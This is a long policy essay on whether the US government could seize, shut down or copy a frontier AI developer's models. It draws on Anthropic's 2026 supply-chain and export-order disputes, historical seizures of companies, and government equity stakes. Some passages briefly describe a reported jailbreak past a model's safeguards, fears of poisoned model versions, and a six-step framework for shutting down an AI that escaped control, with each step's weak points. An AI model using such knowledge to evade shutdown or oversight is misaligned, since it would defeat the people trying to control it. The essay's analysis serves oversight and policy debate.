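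A president cannot make this purchase without Congress. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, explains that the government needs appropriated money to buy shares, and that a 1945 law stops an agency from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Seizing the company first and letting its shareholders sue may not avoid the need for Congress's approval. A standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund pays most court judgments against the United States without a new vote, but judges know that this could leave taxpayers with a huge bill that Congress never approved. In 1994 a federal appeals court refused to read a vague communications law as letting regulators put competitors' equipment in telephone companies' buildings, partly because the owners would have had claims against the Treasury. A court asked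 to read the DPA as authorising a $2 trillion purchase would have far more reason to refuse, and the shareholders could then get an injunction.

Cost is therefore a serious obstacle to buying a leading developer at today's prices, but not to taking what the government is most likely to want. The Pentagon could rent 100,000 chips for 90 days for about 0.02% of Anthropic's December value, and a secure copy of the weights might cost no more than a large software contract.

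The government would also have to pay less in a crash, which is when Ackerman wants it to act. If investors lost faith in AI and Anthropic's shares fell 90% from their December level, the whole company would cost about $220 billion, and shareholders could not blame the government for the fall. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors would be paid first and the shares might be worth nothing. In the 1970s, Congress used its bankruptcy power to move the assets of failed north-eastern railroads into a new company, Conrail, and at first offered the railroads' owners mainly securities instead of cash.

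## Do courts restrain the executive when it cites national security?

An owner's rights to a lawful order and to payment depend on whether a judge will question the government's account of a threat. Two disputes over Anthropic's models tested this in 2026. In one, the Pentagon excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. In the other, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut foreigners off from its best models. A developer fighting a seizure would face the same arguments about danger, urgency and trust, although the government took no servers or weights in either case.

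### One company, two designations

On 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop Anthropic's two limits on military use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump told every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. the next day to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products are found to endanger government systems.

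Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the Pentagon and provide most of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic could have lost its servers without anyone seizing them. Yet Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

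The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. The Pentagon relied on two laws with similar purposes but different wording.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
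| Warning to the supplier | The law requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency can delay if national security is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while her case continued. On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Anthropic therefore lost its Pentagon contracts but could still work for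 other agencies, MeriTalk reported, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* attributes the different early results partly to differences between the two laws. Under the older law, Anthropic could argue that it was not an adversary. That argument was much weaker under the newer law, which covers "any person".

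### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier and that courts owe the government deference on national security. The evidence she found for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

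Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once a model is running on Pentagon systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it goes into use. Government lawyers then dropped the theory that Anthropic could shut down a running model and argued that it might poison a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

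Lin held that distrust was not enough under section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, which has little in common with openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, and Hegseth should have told Congress which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any. Michael's memo, which was meant to justify Hegseth's decision, was dated one business day after Hegseth announced it.

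On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way regardless of the speech. Its own documents made this difficult. Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. At a hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

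Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before officials take away something the law protects. Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

Part of Lin's reasoning would help a developer resist a seizure. Courts give the government extra freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer, and officials wanted that freedom here. Lin refused because punishing a company across the whole economy is an exercise of sovereign power. Taking a company's property plainly is too. But her finding of retaliation depended on officials having insulted the company in public and written down their reasons afterwards. If a government planned a seizure quietly and documented its reasons first, a judge would have much less evidence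 of retaliation.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk that section 4713 covers.

Katsas started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from doing certain things. These restrictions had more than once kept Claude from carrying out government users' requests. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. On this view, a supplier that trains its own values into a product and disagrees with its customer about those values is a risk even if it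 acts openly, so officials do not have to suspect a hidden plot.

Lin had reviewed much the same history and reached the opposite conclusion. In the refusals she discussed, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began when one unnamed executive asked a software supplier a question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Lin wanted a reason to believe that Anthropic would interfere, while Katsas accepted the Pentagon's uncertainty as a reason in itself.

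He had suggested as much at the May hearing, saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The objection is reasonable, but it applies to every advanced model, including those the Pentagon chose instead.

The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 lets an agency act before giving notice if it finds an urgent need. But the process for objecting afterwards can be slow. The court's docket shows that Anthropic had the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

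Five weeks before ruling against Anthropic, the same court had been stricter with the government in a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. It held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai before labelling it a Chinese military company, because officials had not shown any particular need to hurry. But the judges left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, so a company can win on procedure and still suffer the consequences of the decision.

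Katsas rejected the speech claim because he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for supporting tighter regulation of AI. If he is right, the company's public statements were incidental to the decision. Lin had rejected this account of the motive because Anthropic's terms had contained the same limits for two years, during which the government gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work.

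Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, she disagreed about whether Anthropic meets the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. A ruling based on the statutory definition would have decided the case without examining Hegseth's motives.

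### The argument for deference, and the request for rehearing

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to an important technology can unintentionally endanger an operation. Judges cannot easily test a prediction of that danger, and if they wrongly overrule it, soldiers suffer the consequences.

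This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. It does not explain why the Pentagon needed a label that also kept Anthropic out of its contractors' military work. The same argument would easily extend to a seizure, because if a private company's control of a model is itself a danger, the surest remedy is for the state to control the model.

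On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's debates point to different threats.

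The petition was still pending in late November, and the section 4713 exclusion stands until the full court acts. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

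### The order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department moved faster than the Pentagon. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Within hours, the company withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans.

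The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably used the Export Administration Regulations. Under these, officials can notify a company by "is informed" letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. In August 2022 the department used this method to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. The government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026.

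Whether the regulations reach that far depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

A model's weights are the easiest part of it to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model over the internet. The regulations also treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Release means letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or its source code, and a customer who reads Claude's answers learns almost nothing about the weights. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers who are not permanent residents, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

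The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for a controlled hacking tool could qualify. That would justify blocking those answers, but most of what a model writes has nothing to do with weapons.

The broadest reading of export controls treats any foreign use of the model as an export. Officials have not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

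A ban on all foreign use would therefore also have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The government and Anthropic disagreed about this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

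A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. Both sides had already signalled that they wanted to settle the matter quickly. The ban was temporary, and by mid-September ABC News was describing it as over.

A company has fewer legal grounds in such a case than Anthropic had before Judge Lin. Much of her ruling rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges cancel a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress exempted export decisions from that kind of review in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a company must instead show that the order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the department's powers. Even if judges found the evidence about a jailbreak weak, they would have difficulty cancelling the order for that reason alone.

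The government gained no access to the models it had switched off. But it could offer to lift such an order in return for access, and the developer would lose customers every day it spent considering the offer.

### Code and training as free speech

The First Amendment is the obvious constitutional defence against an export order on software, and has worked before. In the 1990s, the government classed encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish one he had written. In *Bernstein v US Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held by two to one that source code is speech, since programmers read it to exchange ideas. The panel struck down the licensing rules because officials could refuse permission without clear standards, firm deadlines or prompt review by a court.

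Those objections fit an "is informed" letter closely. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected but said national security can sometimes outweigh that protection. It sent the case back without deciding whether it did.

Model weights are harder to describe as speech than Bernstein's program was. People can read source code to learn how a program works, but even a model's engineers cannot read its weights that way. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the form that only machines read. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, another appeals court treated code as speech but let the government restrict what the code does. The government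 would argue that it restricted Fable 5 because of what the model could do to a computer network, regardless of any ideas its weights might contain.

Anthropic has a better claim that its choices in training a model are expression. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove posts. It reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's words according to its own standards. A developer seems to act somewhat like an editor when it decides what its model should refuse to write. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of values it chose, and the D.C. Circuit quotes Amodei describing the intended result as "a coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology".

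The comparison has weaknesses. Social media companies in *Moody* were choosing among existing posts, whereas a developer does not see most of its model's answers before the user does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company is still making an expressive choice when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Anthropic also faces a practical difficulty, because the more it stresses that Claude's training expresses the company's values, the more it supports Katsas's view that those values make Claude unpredictable for the army.

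Even if judges accept that training is speech, the protection would depend on what the government does:

- An order to retrain Claude so that it drops its refusals would raise the strongest objection, that of forced expression.
- An order to stop offering a model would silence it, but the government could defend the order as a limit on dangerous functions. The Supreme Court accepted a security argument of this sort in January 2025, when it upheld the law forcing a sale of TikTok.
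- Copying the weights for the army's own use would leave Anthropic free to say, publish and train whatever it liked. Free speech would be a weak defence unless the company could show that officials were punishing it for its opinions.

The First Amendment thus offers least help against the form of state action that comes closest to an actual seizure.

### How long a challenge takes

Anthropic's two supply-chain cases moved quickly for federal litigation. Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after the company sued. Her final ruling came after 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's after 200, even though that court had expedited its case. Bernstein waited four years for an opinion that the Ninth Circuit then withdrew.

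jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best closed ones in about three months. Anthropic's own releases suggest that this is realistic. It announced its Mythos model on 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, and by June it was offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Katsas ruled in September, the models that the Pentagon had fought over in February were at least two generations old.

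The important decision therefore comes in the first few weeks, when a judge chooses whether to block the government while the case continues. Lin's injunction preserved Anthropic's civilian government work for five months, and she noted in August that the government had shown no resulting harm to national security. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the government, which left Anthropic without Pentagon contracts for at least as long. In the June dispute, the models were offline within hours and the lawsuit came 11 days later.

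A developer would struggle to get that early protection against a seizure. Judges usually grant it only for harm that money cannot repair, and the government would reply that the Court of Federal Claims can award compensation for whatever is taken. The April order already treated Anthropic's losses as mainly financial. The developer would have to argue that money cannot make up for a lost secret or a research team that resigns. It would also have to go to court before the handover, because a judge can order officials to return servers but cannot be sure they have deleted every copy of the weights.

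Courts let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning because the group could otherwise move it. Officials would have an even better excuse for seizing model weights without notice, since weights are easier to move or destroy than money. A developer warned that the army was coming could have a copy in another country within a day, and a judge might well accept that as a reason to hear the company only after the seizure.

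### What judges checked and what they accepted

Judges looked hardest at whether officials had the power they claimed. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic failed on this point, since the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it. Lin also compared the stated reasons with what officials had written and done. But she did not rule that Claude was suitable for war, and her order left the Pentagon free to use another supplier.

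The D.C. Circuit deferred to the defence secretary where Lin had asked for evidence. It read the law as covering a supplier's built-in restrictions, then left the secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology. Lin quoted *Holder v Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) on the duty of judges to keep reviewing security decisions, but in that case the Supreme Court accepted the government's prediction and ruled in its favour.

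A president who tried to take over an AI developer today would first have to defend his legal authority to do so. Judges could rule against him on that point, as they did in the steel case, without questioning whether the danger was real. If Congress clearly authorized the president to seize AI systems in an emergency, the dispute would mostly be about whether an emergency existed and whether the company's model mattered to it. The September ruling suggests that the government could win on those questions with two determined judges and a short memo.

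## Can a seizure or shutdown be carried out?

A president who wins in court still needs other people to carry out the order. jhallard argues that this dependence limits a government more than the law does, because a determined government can change the law. How true that is depends on whether officials want to stop a model, copy it or build the next one.

### Who can switch a model off

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that if an AI system escaped its operators' control, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. The paper covers models already in use. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so officials might have to look for it in a small, inconspicuous building.

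They treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who must act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud company | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
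| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's operator | Many companies have to act, under laws that are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using computers abroad |

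The government appears only at the last step, and even there it shares the job with the companies that run the grid.

In the paper's main example, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The adapted system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. Officials might call the developer first, but its licence gives it no control over the adapted system or the hardware. If the firm did nothing, officials would have to turn to the data centre's operator, which has other customers there and may have broken no law.

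Cutting the building's network links would involve several more companies. The president could order this under section 706 of the Communications Act only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Cutting off the electricity would be no easier. Congress wrote section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the main federal emergency authority over electricity, to maintain supply in a shortage, not to cut off one customer. Even if the utility agreed to help, the data centre would probably have backup generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A grid operator would have even less control over sites that generate all their own electricity.

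If the companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. But government lawyers would first have to decide which company to name and what legal duty it had. A search warrant might be quicker in the paper's example, because breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime and agents could take the machines as evidence.

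A shutdown is much faster when the developer controls the model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, officials did not need to find any servers, because Anthropic ran the service and would have faced penalties for disobeying. The Brown paper covers cases where the developer cannot or will not act.

The paper also sets aside the worst emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles and soldiers could disable a generator as well as a power line. In the less extreme case it examines, the law is a large part of the practical problem, because officials may know which building they want to shut down but lack clear authority over the people who could do it.

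Congress could supply that authority. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not even settled who would trigger a kill switch or what it would shut off.

### How the government ran the railroads

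A government that seizes a company has to keep it running. The biggest American attempt began on 28 December 1917, when President Wilson took control of the railroads because wartime traffic had jammed them. The system had about 2,900 companies and 1.7 million employees. Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

McAdoo kept the people who knew how to run trains. His *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918) describes dividing the country into seven regions, each under an experienced railway executive with wide discretion. These executives had to give up their company posts so that they answered only to the government. Many other company officers also became federal officials, while some stayed with the companies to look after the shareholders' interests.

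Government control of the railroads worked well during the war. A shortage of 148,000 freight cars in November 1917 became a small surplus a year later, and the railroads carried more than 6.4 million soldiers, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). Much of the improvement came from pooling freight cars and tracks that rival companies had kept for themselves, a kind of cooperation that competition law had discouraged before the government took control.

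The government paid well for this cooperation. Congress guaranteed investors the railroads' average operating income from the three years before the takeover, according to Claussen's *Railroad Administration, US*. Wages rose, and 2 million employees got an eight-hour day. Managers, shippers and unions still became less willing to accept restrictions once the fighting stopped, and the government returned the railroads on 1 March 1920. The takeover cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

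A government that took over several AI developers might also gain by pooling their hardware. jhallard thinks a rival developer would immediately know how to use extra chips, but would find it harder to use research improvements designed around another company's model. Pooling could therefore get more work out of the existing chips without improving the next model.

### The factories seized in the Second World War

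The Roosevelt administration seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, according to a history quoted by the consulting firm WestExec. Most of these seizures changed little. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) describes the usual arrangement as a flag, some placards and a few officers at the gate, with the company's own president often serving as the government's manager. Under the standard order, officials had to leave managers in charge as far as possible. The strikers went back to work in every case except a coal miners' strike in 1945.

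The government usually aimed to restart production and then leave. On 29 August 1944, Roosevelt (1944) ordered the army to return the seized plants within 60 days of finding that they were as productive as before the dispute. Such seizures show that officials could get people to resume familiar work, but they are weak evidence that officials could run a company themselves.

The army had more trouble when it removed the managers or they refused to help. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), an official army history, describes how the army took over Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker in New Jersey, in October 1941 after a series of strikes. Production soon returned to normal. *Time* reported that the army insisted that the directors dismiss the president and vice president before it would give the plant back. It returned the plant on 29 December, but within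 three months the company had fallen behind again. Production improved only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. This is one small company at the start of a war, so other problems may have contributed, but changing the management did not solve the company's problems.

The two top executives of S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made artillery shells, also held a controlling interest in it, so the army could not get the owners to replace them. Instead, the army brought in the Murray Company of Texas, which normally made cotton-processing machinery, to run the plant for the rest of the war. The army never used this method again. By the end of the war, it could get shells more cheaply elsewhere, but it stayed at the plant partly because leaving would have undermined the government's labour policy.

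Montgomery Ward, the retailer whose seizure produced the dispute over what counts as a plant, resisted most stubbornly. The army moved in on 28 December 1944 and had to take the company's records, dismiss store managers and senior supervisors, and occupy extra sites outside the labour dispute. It kept control until October 1945 and by then had put most of the union's demands into effect, but only after months of delay in the courts.

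In these disputes the government usually had either the workers or the managers on its side. The unions at Woods and Montgomery Ward wanted it to enforce terms that the managers had rejected. When the army seized leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, in November 1943 to end a strike, the managers cooperated, and 82% of the workforce turned up on the day the tanneries reopened. If a president seized an AI developer because it had refused a military contract, managers and researchers might both oppose the seizure, and the wartime cases are not a good test of whether it would work then.

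### Why an AI developer would be harder to run

Seizure did not tie workers to their jobs, even in wartime. The law banned strikes at seized plants, but Willcox and Landis note that individual workers could still quit. In December 1944 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, told draft boards to call up men under 38 who left essential jobs without permission. The army drafted more than 12,000 men under the policy. Yet in January and February 1945, at least 300,000 people left top-priority war jobs to look for peacetime work, according to a journalist whom Fairchild and Grossman quote. Another 400,000 people took top-priority war jobs in the same two months. A factory could replace many of the workers it lost, but an AI developer that depends on a few senior researchers would find that harder.

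AI researchers have quit or threatened to quit over disagreements with their employers. jhallard points out that senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after disagreeing with OpenAI about safety. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. Those employees had a ready alternative and wanted to protect the value of their shares, so the case does not prove that they would give up well-paid jobs to defy a president. Researchers on work visas would have another reason to stay, because the government could make it harder for them to work elsewhere.

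The company would have trouble escaping by moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use emergency economic powers to stop a developer from transferring money, hardware or model weights out of the country. But blocking those transfers would not make researchers come to work or put in effort.

Replacing a seized developer's researchers would be expensive. jhallard estimates that a top researcher may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) dismisses the idea that a government could build leading AI with lower-paid staff who believe in public service. He was criticising a plan for publicly owned AI rather than a seizure, but a government that lost a developer's researchers would face the same job market. The government could keep paying the old salaries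 at a seized company, but shares would be harder to replace because employees would no longer own part of a fast-growing private business.

The seized factories generally had their own machines, whereas Anthropic rents most of its computing power from other companies. Officials who took control of Anthropic would need these suppliers to keep serving it. The suppliers probably would if the government paid the bills, since they already sell to the government and would lose money on idle chips. But if the government drove away Anthropic's investors, it might have to take on the lease payments. Suppliers are therefore more of a financial obstacle than a practical one.

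The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. An artillery shell made in 1942 was still useful in 1945, but competitors can overtake a frontier model within months. Roosevelt's army could return a factory once production was back to its old level. An AI developer that only maintained its old level would soon fall behind, so officials running one would have to keep improving its product, which no wartime seizure required to nearly the same degree.

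### What the government needs for each aim

A government needs the most cooperation when its aim is to build a better model. Researchers have to choose the right experiments, engineers have to keep huge training runs going, and somebody has to keep paying for computing power. If the best staff leave or stop trying, the government may get an expensive company that makes mediocre models. Forcing an unwilling team to build the next frontier model is therefore the aim most likely to fail for practical reasons.

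The government could get around some of these obstacles by taking the data centres and giving them to another developer willing to help. The Murray Company played a similar role at S. A. Woods, although making shells was much closer to its normal business than frontier research is to most companies' work. The new developer would need a strong team of its own. Legal difficulties would also remain, because officials would have to break or take over the cloud companies' contracts.

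Staff resistance matters much less when a government wants to stop a model. Researchers who resigned after a stop order might even help the government by slowing the developer's work on a successor. The developer's managers can usually switch off a service they control, as Anthropic did in June. Stopping a model is harder when copies are running in other companies' buildings or abroad, or when people have already downloaded the weights. These obstacles would defeat a complete ban on a widely copied model, but not an order to close one company's service.

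A government that wants to use an existing model needs a copy of the weights and the code that runs them, suitable servers, and a small team that understands the system, but it does not need the developer's researchers to keep working. The Pentagon's use of Claude shows that this is feasible. The model ran on military systems outside Anthropic's control, although the Pentagon still relied on cloud companies and on Anthropic's earlier work to set it up.

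The copy would become outdated, which is a serious problem in cyberwarfare, where jhallard thinks small advantages matter, but it could still sort documents or write routine software for years. A copy that stayed inside a military network would not interrupt the company's public service, so investors and customers would have less reason to leave than after a takeover. The government might need only a few employees to hand over the files. The practical obstacles jhallard describes would do little to prevent that, so the developer would have to rely mainly on the law.

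## Does the state gain control by agreement instead?

A government that has the owner's consent does not need a seizure law, a favourable court or employees willing to work under orders. Since 2025 the Trump administration has got shares, vetoes and safety pledges from dozens of companies by agreement. Opposition to nationalisation has not stopped these agreements, although most of them give the state far less control than a seizure would.

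### How a threat produces an agreement

In 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel wanted to buy U.S. Steel. The president can block a foreign takeover that endangers national security, and President Biden blocked this one in January. Harrell writes that the Trump administration made clear it would not permit the sale unless the government received a "golden share", a special share with its own voting rights. The companies could have abandoned the sale, but they accepted the condition, and in June Trump amended Biden's order to let it go ahead.

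An owner in this position compares the cost of agreeing with the expected cost of refusing. Suppose officials threaten an AI developer with a stop order that would cost it $2 billion in sales before a court lifted it, and the developer sees a 25% chance that they mean it. The expected cost of refusing is $500 million, so accepting any demand that costs less would save the developer money. If a judge would suspend the order within days and limit the loss to $100 million, the expected cost falls to $25 million. Legal limits therefore affect how much officials can extract, but a company may still give in to the threat of an order it would eventually defeat in court.

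Intel had more than one reason to make a deal. The Biden administration had awarded it nearly $8 billion to build American chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022. By 2025 Intel was delaying its Ohio plant, and Harrell thinks it may have been unable to meet its commitments, which would have let the government reclaim money. On 7 August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Tan, who kept his job, visited the White House four days later, and on 22 August Trump announced that the government was taking 9.9% of the company.

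Threats do not always work. Anthropic kept its limits on military use when Hegseth threatened it with the DPA, and the Pentagon then excluded it as a supply-chain risk. A developer whose researchers might resign if it gave way has an unusually strong reason to refuse. But other developers saw the Pentagon carry out a threat against Anthropic, so they are more likely to believe the next one.

### What the government owns

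The federal government held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Klaassen calls them "bids for control", unlike the shares that earlier governments bought in rescues and planned to sell. But the amount of control varies greatly.

| Company | What the government got | Likely legal basis | Control it gives |
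|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | The DPA's rules on foreign takeovers | A say over moving the company abroad, cutting promised investment or relocating jobs |
| Intel | 433 million shares (9.9%) for $8.9 billion | The CHIPS Act and the Commerce Department's broad contracting powers | No board seat, and a promise to vote with the board on most matters |
| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | Shares and warrants for 15% | Title III of the DPA, which funds industrial capacity | A large minority stake, plus influence as a guaranteed buyer |
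| L3Harris's missile business | A $1 billion investment convertible into shares | The Pentagon has not said | Influence mainly as a customer |

The government's single golden share in U.S. Steel gives it more formal power over that company than its 433 million shares in Intel give it over Intel. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and it dropped the plan. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model or the transfer of its weights abroad without buying or running the company.

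None of the laws in the table expressly lets the government buy shares in these companies. Harrell thinks some of them are worded broadly enough to allow it if the company agrees, although he considers the Intel deal contrary to the spirit of the CHIPS Act. In 2022 Senators Sanders and Warren proposed requiring chipmakers to give the government shares or warrants in return for grants, but the Senate did not adopt their amendment.

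*Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's share purchases are probably unlawful. The White House asked Congress to give the Pentagon explicit power to buy shares. Congress did not, but the Pentagon started buying them anyway. If it relied on Title III of the DPA, the president had to certify an industrial shortage and notify Congress, and Congress normally had to authorise any spending above $50 million. Press writes that the president did not notify Congress. The Pentagon has also pointed to a fund for the defence industry, but in December 2025 Congress listed the fund's permitted uses, and buying shares is not among them.

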